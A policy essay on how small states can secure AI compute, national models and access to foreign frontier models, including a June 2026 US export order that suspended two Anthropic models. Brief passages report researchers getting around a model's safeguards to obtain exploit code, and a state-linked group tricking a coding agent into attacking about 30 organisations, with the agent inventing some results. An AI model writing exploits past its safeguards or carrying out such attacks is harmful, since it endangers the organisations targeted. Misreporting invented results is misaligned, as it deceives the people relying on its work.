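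That advantage disappears if a foreign company runs the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee sovereignty when foreign firms operate them. One example is the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud in the United Arab Emirates, a country of about 11 million people. CNAS lists its budget as $3.54 billion, its hardware as more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and its operator as the American company Oracle. The arrangement has the benefit of keeping government data inside the emirate, but Oracle is still subject to American law.

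Of the 25 projects that disclosed a base model, 14 had used Meta's Llama. They can keep using their existing copies, but Meta might not publish the next version.

### Apertus and SEA-LION

Switzerland and Singapore are both rich, have fewer than 10 million people and run national research computers, but Switzerland trained an AI model from scratch, while Singapore adapts models that others have trained.

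Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published the weights, training data and code so anyone can check how it was made. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering (SATW), describes Apertus as a research project that trains specialists and as a base on which others can build applications. When version 1.5 was released in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS (2026)).

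The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that 4,096 chips could train the larger version in about 90 days. That is 8.8 million chip-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $27 million. Switzerland paid less in cash because it already owned the Alps supercomputer. According to SATW, it was lucky to have bought the chips before the United States restricted their export. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the wider research programme started with more than 10 million chip-hours and received CHF 20 million from the body that runs the federal universities.

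Adapting an existing model costs a tiny fraction of this. GoTo, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, built an Indonesian-language model on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 in eight days (Yeo, 2026, *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*). The main training took five days on 64 chips, or 7,680 chip-hours, which would cost about $23,000 at the same $3 per chip-hour. Staff and data cost extra, and GoTo had to work with universities, government agencies and media companies to collect the text. Even so, adapting the model took less than a thousandth of the computing needed to train one from scratch, so a state needs a reason other than language to do the latter.

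Switzerland's reasons for building Apertus are openness and skills, and these have attracted some users. The model had more than four million downloads after a year, and its community lead knew of at least 70 deployments, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential documents on its own systems, and CNAS reports that the canton's adapted version translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Current AI, a non-profit partnership for public-interest AI, chose Apertus as the base for a new chatbot (Petersen, in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*).

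Apertus also has clear weaknesses. Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses it for clients, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5 added images, audio and better reasoning, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Apertus 1.5* that fully open models still trail models whose developers publish only the weights. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested whether every part of a model's answers was supported by the sources it was given. Apertus lagged behind commercial models, and Liip has not used it for clients. Apertus also takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing time, which other researchers could use.

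The national programme AI Singapore began SEA-LION in 2023 to serve Southeast Asian languages that global developers neglect. SEA-LION is one of two model families in a programme of S$70 million (about US$55 million), and a Singaporean minister described it as "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The programme's budget is well above the single-digit millions in Woodward and Rogoyski's table, but it covers several years and also pays for training engineers.

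In November 2025, AI Singapore released a version of SEA-LION built on Alibaba's Qwen model instead of Meta's, with technical help from Alibaba (TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025)). Alibaba had trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the regional adaptation added 100 billion, or less than 0.3 percent of that. SEA-LION now has versions based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Singapore can therefore switch to whichever base is best without depending on one country's models, though it has to repeat the adaptation and testing each time.

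There is less evidence of use for SEA-LION than for Apertus. SEA-LION had about 235,000 downloads by May 2025, and GoTo was among its first users (Malay Mail (2025)), but GoTo's October 2026 model builds directly on Gemma. A large company with its own engineers may need a public project's data and tests more than its finished model. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists from 87 to about 2,900 downloads for individual versions, though the site normally counts only the past month. When an opposition member of parliament asked in February 2026 how the government measured results, the ministry pointed to skills gained and named users such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore, but gave no usage figures (MDDI (2026)). The skills may justify the spending, but Parliament cannot judge that without knowing how many engineers the programme trained and where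 they work now.

Teo said that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders" because it does not have enough money. It plans to spend just over S$1 billion on public AI research over five years, or about US$157 million a year (The Star's *Singapore pours US$786mil into race to become AI powerhouse* (2026)). American private investment in AI was US$285.9 billion in 2025, about 1,800 times as much. Singapore hopes instead to attract companies and researchers by being a place where they can test and use AI safely.

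### Building a frontier model together

Countries that cannot afford to build a frontier model alone might share one. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries could split the cost of training, and each could then run the model as much as it needs on its own machines.

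Sharing the cost of training could save a small state a lot of money. Suppose a group of countries with a combined GDP of $20 trillion trains one model a year for $3 billion and splits the cost in proportion to GDP. The example economy would pay 1.25 percent, or $37.5 million, which is less than its budget for domestic machines. But if training costs kept growing 3.5-fold each year, its share would be $131 million in the second year and $459 million in the third.

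The essay argues that the computing power is coming. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. Together, the five would roughly match one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at about 550,000 chips. One gigafactory could still hold the kind of training cluster that frontier developers used in 2026, if its members were willing to turn away most other users for months. Switzerland's argument over Apertus suggests that this would be unpopular.

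Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people such as a Canadian working in California, so it measures how many people might be persuaded to join, and many of them would have to leave very well-paid jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski add that frontier laboratories have accumulated know-how that money alone does not buy.

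The most serious objection to pooling is that it may be too slow. The essay cites as precedents the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER, whose members signed their agreement in 2006 and are still building the reactor. In AI, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, so if governments spent two years choosing a site and a director, rivals could then match the planned model with an eighth of the computing. The essay accepts that a joint project would need faster governance than some earlier ones had.

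Members would also have to agree on who holds the trained weights, whether to publish them, which military uses to allow and what happens when a country leaves. France's computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which several centres train one model without sharing their data. This would ease disputes about data but would not settle who controls the model. A small state should insist on the right to keep and run its own copy, because otherwise it would still depend on a foreign provider, though a European rather than an American one.

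Cost remains a problem even when members share it. The project would still need American-designed chips, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does. The joint model would also compete with open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which are free to download. Supporters can reply that foreign companies and governments may stop the supply of free models, and that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the leaders with smaller budgets. A project that aimed to stay a year behind the frontier would cost less and would still protect its members if they lost access to foreign models. A small state could reasonably join such a project if the agreement caps its contribution and guarantees it a copy of the model.

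### Signs of a bad choice

Idle chips are the easiest failure to measure. If the example economy's machines stood unused half the time, it would waste about $19 million a year in lost value alone. Machines bought only for emergencies will otherwise sit idle, so the government should run routine public work on them, which also tests whether they would cope in a crisis. Switzerland offers 10 to 20 million chip-hours a year through open competitions. A queue of applicants for such time is good evidence that a machine is worth having.

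A model can fail in the same way while its download count rises, because a download may be just one student trying it out. A better test is to count the services that would stop if the model were withdrawn, and to ask their managers whether they would choose it without a subsidy. If a free model with a few days of local training does better on the same tests, the state should stop training its own unless the skills gained or the openness justify the cost.

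When rented equipment is sold as "sovereign", the contract matters more than the location. Officials should find out who can switch the service off, who holds the encryption keys, and which country's courts can give the operator orders. If the answer is foreign in every case, the buyer is getting only local storage and should pay no more than that is worth. Announcements can also mislead, since CNAS found that some of the projects it tracks are not yet operating.

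Spending on AI can also crowd out spending on basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that money spent on securing essential services almost certainly buys more protection today than the same money spent on training models. If a country is paying for a national model while its power companies still take weeks to install urgent software fixes, it should move some of that money to the companies' security.

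## Keeping access to foreign models that can be withdrawn

A country that owns some computing hardware and an adapted model will still rent its best AI from abroad. It therefore needs to know how a foreign government can cut off access, and what would keep working afterwards. The United States provided a real case in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

The American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, it identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's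 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

After the US government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own offices, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

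The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code.

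On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to ‘trusted partners’* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not help foreign operators such as a power company in Estonia.

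The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer, and Mythos 5 was still available only to the American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access for its foreign partners.

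### How export law reached a running model

American export law covers goods, software and technical know-how that leave the country. It also treats the release of controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

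The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

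The department had never used these powers in this way. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped within months, had covered only the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also treated the use of a model on an American server as an export, although it had told companies in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or know-how changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Finally, the department used a regulation about spies in a few hostile countries to impose a licence requirement on every foreigner in the world, whereas the Diffusion Rule had given 18 close allies easier terms.

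HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, did sue, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended while that case was still new, so the department can still try the same reasoning on another company.

### What small states lost, and what followed

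Reports from small states describe more alarm than damage. In New Zealand, Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 & Mythos 5 after US order* that customers had lost the two models but kept the rest. A Green member of parliament there called the country "vulnerable" without control over the models it uses, according to interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI*. Modest damage would be expected, because the models had been on sale for three days and few organisations could have rebuilt their work around them. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose production work stopped mid-task. The Cypriot news outlet Politis reports in *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months. A company halfway through a job like that on 12 June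 would have been in serious trouble.

A later cut-off could be worse. On the earlier estimate, going without AI would cost the example economy about $20 billion a year once its competitors had spent a decade adopting it, so an 18-day cut-off would cost about $1 billion. If older models could still deliver 90 percent of the value, as they probably could in June, the loss would fall to about $100 million. Neither figure includes the cost of confusion in the first few days.

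Since June the US government has had more influence over who gets new American models first. The trade publication Compliance Week reports that an executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving them up to 30 days with a model before its release, but created no power to require a licence. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the result as a de facto licensing regime.

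Under such a regime, a small state can fall behind without any hostile act. A bank in Tallinn may get a model weeks after its competitor in New York because nobody in Washington had a reason to put the Tallinn bank on the first list. Most countries were already left out before June. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 200 institutions in 15 countries so that they could look for security flaws, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

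### Why cyber defenders need access

A delay of some weeks does the most harm in computer security, where attackers and defenders use the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though it invented some results, which the attackers had to check by hand. The need for skilled labour used to limit the number of attacks, but that limit is weakening. Britain's cybersecurity agency put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65.

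Defenders gain from the same abilities. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed it before criminals could use it. A government that loses such tools while its attackers keep theirs has to find the same flaws by hand. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European security, concluded that the June order hurt defenders, although the US government had meant it to stop attackers.

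In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti hacked the finance ministry of Costa Rica, a country of about 5 million people, and encrypted the ministry's files. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and traders went back to paper forms. The attacks spread to other public bodies, and in May the government declared a national emergency. A large country might have contained such damage within one region or agency, but in a small country a single ministry may run the only customs system, and the same few specialists may have to repair everything.

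Conti managed this without today's models, and most successful break-ins still result from basic failures such as missing software updates and default passwords. Losing a frontier model for a few weeks would therefore matter little to a ministry that has neglected those basics. The loss would matter more for software written at home, such as a tax portal or hospital records system. An American company will check its own operating system with the best model available and send the fix to Costa Rica along with everyone else, but nobody abroad will check a small country's own software, so that is where the country most needs its own frontier access.

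### Whether lost sales deter a cut-off

What happened in June is an example of what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponised interdependence. Networks tend to develop a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Farrell and Newman's examples were financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of products from one or two countries.

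The June order was a chokepoint, but relying on American providers also carries a less visible panopticon risk, that the American government could gain access to customers' data. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it has promised to show American agencies its threat reports before publishing them. Nothing in these arrangements shows that officials read customers' prompts, but a foreign ministry should assume that whatever it sends to an American provider could be subject to an American court order.

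Many people doubt that a producer state would use a chokepoint against its own customers, because its companies need foreign revenue. *Import Imperatives*, Leicht's essay on how middle powers should buy AI, calls an outright cut-off a nuclear option that would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years. A cut-off would also undermine the Trump administration's campaign to export American AI, a conflict Kerry (2026) describes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*.

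The events of June give this argument mixed support. Foreign revenue did not prevent the order, which came only days after Anthropic filed plans for a public listing, according to the German broadcaster DW. The officials who signed the letter did not bear the company's losses, and the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law as the most convenient tool. If so, foreign customers could have done nothing to prevent the order.

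Foreign revenue may have shortened the episode. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that officials wanted a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. Some customers did look elsewhere. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that the French prime minister announced a civil service tool based on the French developer Mistral, and that the Canadian developer Cohere spoke of "huge" interest. Announcements and enquiries involve little commitment, though, and do not show how much business American companies lost.

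American users had also lost access, including the National Security Agency, which was testing Mythos at the time. That pressure may be missing next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's briefing, advises developers and customers to consider checking users' nationality. Once a developer can do so reliably, an order can cut off foreigners without affecting Americans. A small state has even less protection against an order aimed at it alone, because five million people account for very little of any developer's revenue.

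Suppliers that cut off access lose mostly in the long run, as customers turn to alternatives. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Small states cannot build an equivalent for AI by themselves, so they need cheaper protection.

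### Contracts and assurances

Leicht separates three risks for a country that imports AI. The seller may raise prices, it may ration supply when computing power is short, or the seller's government may cut the country off. Contracts work best against price rises and rationing. A government buying for its whole public sector can ask for fixed prices, reserved capacity and the right to take its prompts, settings and training data to another supplier. Leicht would go further and have governments sign framework agreements with the main developers, which would also set minimum terms for private firms. Small states have reason to do this because few of their companies are large enough to negotiate for themselves.

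The most useful contract clause for withdrawals keeps the previous model running for a fixed period after a new one appears, and switches the customer to it automatically if the new one is withdrawn. In June that would have restored service within minutes, since Anthropic's older models were still legal to use. The contract should also suspend minimum payments during a withdrawal and require the provider to report any order affecting the service as soon as the law allows.

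No contract can oblige a company to disobey its own government. Anthropic acted within a few hours of receiving the letter, so a promise of 30 days' notice would have been useless. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that firms' usual continuity plans overlooked this danger because they are written for cases where a supplier fails and can be made to fix the problem.

Government-to-government assurances address the cause directly. A small state might ask the United States to promise consultation before any cut-off, time to switch, and continued access for named hospitals, utilities and security teams. The exemption of 26 June suggests that the list of named organisations deserves the most effort, because officials found it easier to exempt organisations they already knew. A government can prepare by vetting its critical operators and giving Washington their details before a crisis. Singapore is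 already seeking "trusted access" under American chip rules, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure ‘trusted access’ to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). It could seek the same for models.

Assurances hold only as long as the larger state wants to keep them. The June letter made no exception for treaty allies or for members of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. A written promise would still make it politically harder to cut off access, and it might give an official in Washington a reason to contact the smaller state first.

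### Several suppliers

Using more than one supplier protects a country against trouble at a single company, but much less against its government. Suppose that each American supplier has a 4 percent chance a year of failing for reasons of its own, and that there is a 1 percent chance that Washington cuts off all of them. With one supplier, the risk of losing access is about 5 percent. With two it is

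1% + (4% × 4%) ≈ 1.2%

A third American supplier would lower the risk only to about 1.0 percent, because the shared 1 percent remains. With one American supplier and one elsewhere, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 percent. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers, adding a second supplier under a different government reduces the risk more than adding a third under the same one.

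A second American supplier would have been enough in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. The alternatives outside the United States have drawbacks, since Mistral and Cohere are much smaller than the American leaders and a Chinese service exposes its users' data to another producer state. When one large supplier disappears, its customers all turn to the same few replacements, which may not have enough chips to serve them. A small country should pay to reserve some capacity with its second supplier and use it every week to maintain recent experience of the model.

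### Open weights as insurance

An open-weight model run on domestic machines is the only one of these defences that no foreign government can switch off. The previous section gives an estimate of what the machines would cost. How well the model protects a country depends on how far it trails the best closed models.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it was the most capable open-weight model in cyber tests. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards,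 so paying customers would get less out of them than these scores imply.

The gap is smaller in everyday defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the task in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, found the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. A defender who loses access could therefore still do much of the routine checking, but would do worse on long, difficult jobs. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so criminals can use it too. A country that falls back on Kimi K3 would have roughly the same capabilities as those criminals, and weaker ones than any state with better models.

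All these results date from one month in 2026, and developers on both sides have kept working since. A stored model doesn't improve, but attackers' tools do, so the government should download each major release, keep copies at two sites and regularly compare them with the best rented model on the government's own tasks. It also needs to keep engineers who can do this work, since stored weights are useless to a ministry that can't run them.

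CEPA observes that open models appeal partly because no country can suddenly ban their use, but this protects only the copies a country has already downloaded, not its supply of new models. China could tell its companies to stop publishing weights, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, a possibility that Woodward and Rogoyski take from the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics institute. A ban on new releases would work much better than American attempts to control encryption in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could copy the code and mathematicians anywhere could write more. Anyone can copy weights too, but training better ones takes enormous computing power. A country could soften the loss by building versions of its national model on several base models, as Singapore has done, and by using a European model such as Apertus, though these would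 be less capable.

### Rehearsed switching

All of these arrangements can fail when access is withdrawn if nobody has practised using them. Roy Ka-Wei Lee's opinion article *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a government chatbot in which a small local model answers everyday questions, a frontier model takes the harder ones and staff decide anything sensitive. Losing the frontier model would slow or limit such a service but not stop it.

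A drill would start with a fixed set of the organisation's own tasks, with correct answers and a maximum acceptable error rate. The staff then block the main model without warning, move the work to the replacement, and record how long the move takes, how many answers are wrong and which jobs stop altogether. This can reveal problems that rarely show up in a written plan, such as an agent leaving a long task half-finished in a state that its replacement cannot continue. If a country's machines can run only 46 copies of a large model, as in the example economy, the drill must also settle whose work comes first, since the health service and the tax office will both expect priority.

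Rehearsal can shorten an interruption, but it cannot make the replacement as good as the original. If the cut-off lasts a year, exporters will lose business to competitors who still have the better model, even if the switch went smoothly. Rehearsal also works only while some staff remember how to do the job unaided. An office that has dismissed most of its translators or caseworkers has no human fallback to rehearse, so the drill should include a few hours without any model.

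Some warning signs appear well before access is cut off. Officials can record how many days after its US release each model becomes available in their country, and how often the model refuses legitimate requests from their security teams. If the delays grow, or a provider starts asking for users' passports, the government should repeat the drills and reserve more capacity elsewhere without waiting for a letter from Washington.

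## Bargaining for chips and data centres

Running a fallback model domestically requires chips, and the best ones come from American companies and are subject to American export law. A small state can buy a few thousand chips outright. It can also let foreign companies build data centres on its territory and ask for part of the computing power in return. Hosting data centres brings in far more hardware than the state could afford to buy, but the state does not own it.

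### What a host can offer and ask for

Developers want electricity above all, and they want it soon. Chatham House thinks energy could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the United States, and that it may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. The date of the grid connection can matter more than the price of the power. At the chip prices given earlier, a 500-megawatt site would hold about $13 billion of hardware. If the chips last four years, they lose about $270 million in value every month. A year's electricity would cost about $300 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. A country that can connect the site one month sooner therefore saves the developer almost as much as a year of free power would.

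A cold climate helps because cooling takes less electricity, which is part of the appeal of Sweden, Canada and Finland. Undersea cables matter mostly for uses that need fast responses. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a user 3,200 kilometres away waits an extra 32 milliseconds for a round trip. That delay is noticeable in a voice call but irrelevant to training or to an agent that works for an hour. Developers also look for courts they trust and a government that will not change the terms after construction, while the American government wants a host that will keep the chips away from China.

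In return, a host can ask for reserved computing capacity, access to models, tax revenue and investment in the grid. It needs to know who can deliver each of these. The owner of the machines can reserve capacity, but only the developer can promise access to its models, and the developer's government can override that promise. The host can collect profit tax only on profits that companies book locally. Grid investment is the easiest to secure, since the host can refuse to connect a data centre until the money arrives.

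Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate early, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. A country that hosts a mine or oil field usually gains bargaining power once the investor has spent its money, a pattern economists call the obsolescing bargain. Data centres follow this pattern only in part, because the building and grid connection cannot move, but the owner has to replace the chips every few years and can install the next generation in another country. A host can protect itself by making the power allocation lapse if the owner lets the data centre run down.

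### How Washington rations chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in the United States and 18 partner countries could get advanced chips almost freely. Five of the 18 were small states: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and could get almost none.

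All other countries were in the middle tier, including Singapore, Switzerland, Israel, Austria, Luxembourg, Iceland and the three Baltic states. Each faced a cap of about 50,000 chips up to 2027, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023. That many H100s would draw around 70 megawatts. Companies that met American security standards could apply for more. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's stated purpose as giving access to destinations willing to accept such safeguards. The tiers did not follow alliances, since Ireland, which has never joined NATO, was in the top tier and Iceland, a founding member, was in the middle one.

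The cap never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but earlier that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration promised a replacement but left its content unclear, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. For the next year and a half, a middle-tier country did not know how many chips it could buy in two years' time, about as long as a large data centre takes to build.

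Older restrictions on Chinese companies stayed in force. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it was located. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from data centres in South-East Asia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region.

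A new rule closed that route on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s, or about a megawatt of equipment, but far fewer of the newest chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

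The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion. American-owned operators in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Singapore is the only small state among them. Its own data centre companies now need permission to buy chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can install there without it, and every operator has to check who ultimately owns its customers.

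Within ten days Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries on the list, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Singapore's deputy prime minister said the next day that the government had not confirmed this. Past deals may also cause trouble. Garekar writes that renting the chips to Chinese companies was legal until the new rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that the department's text takes a different, contestable view of some earlier arrangements.

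In response, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would facilitate American checks on how chips were being used, but would not enforce other countries' export controls for them. On 1 December a senior American official, Jacob Helberg, praised this cooperation and said Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). This reply is promising but does not grant any licences, so a better measure of progress is how many Singapore-owned operators get licences in the coming months, and how long they wait.

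The rule makes the choice of tenants part of the bargain for any host. Chinese customers may pay well, but serving them puts other tenants' chip supply at risk. The rule also weakens listed hosts in negotiations with American cloud companies, which know that a competitor from the host country may not get its chips.

### The UAE's campus

The United Arab Emirates is larger and much richer than most small states, with state investment funds worth well over a trillion dollars. In May 2025 it and the United States unveiled plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt site covering ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group, would build the campus and run it with American companies, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI later announced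 that its Stargate UAE project would occupy the first phase.

The UAE accepted substantial conditions. The two governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the UAE promised strict measures against diversion and closer checks on customers. It also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. It had already made a political concession in 2023 by cutting all its AI ties with China, DW reports, citing the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

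Chips followed slowly. In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts each, that many chips would need about 46 to 63 megawatts, around 1 percent of the planned campus's power capacity. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing the requirements. Other hosts could then work out what they would have to do to get a similar approval.

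During 2026 the administration went further and let certain companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without asking permission each time. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* describes this as a boost to the UAE's plans. Construction has since finished on two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and G42's subsidiary Khazna is now commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. More than eighteen months after the announcement, the UAE has built about 4 percent of the promised 5 gigawatts, though this is quick by construction standards.

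The rest is uncertain. The finished campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Iran has also made it a military target. Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate and showed a map of the site beside an air base used by American forces. Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE is now redrawing the single campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground, as Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Whether the government has approved the new plan, and what it will cost, has not been made public. One security company told Fattah and colleagues that walls and server protection add 5 to 7 percent to a site's cost, but that air defences and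 tunnels would add much more. A host near a hostile power has to include this protection in the price.

### Norway and Ireland

Norway, with 5.6 million people, can offer developers cheap hydropower in the north, which produces more than it uses and has too few lines to send the surplus south. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near Narvik with an initial capacity of 230 megawatts and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The partners promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers, but did not publish how many chips this would cover or at what price.

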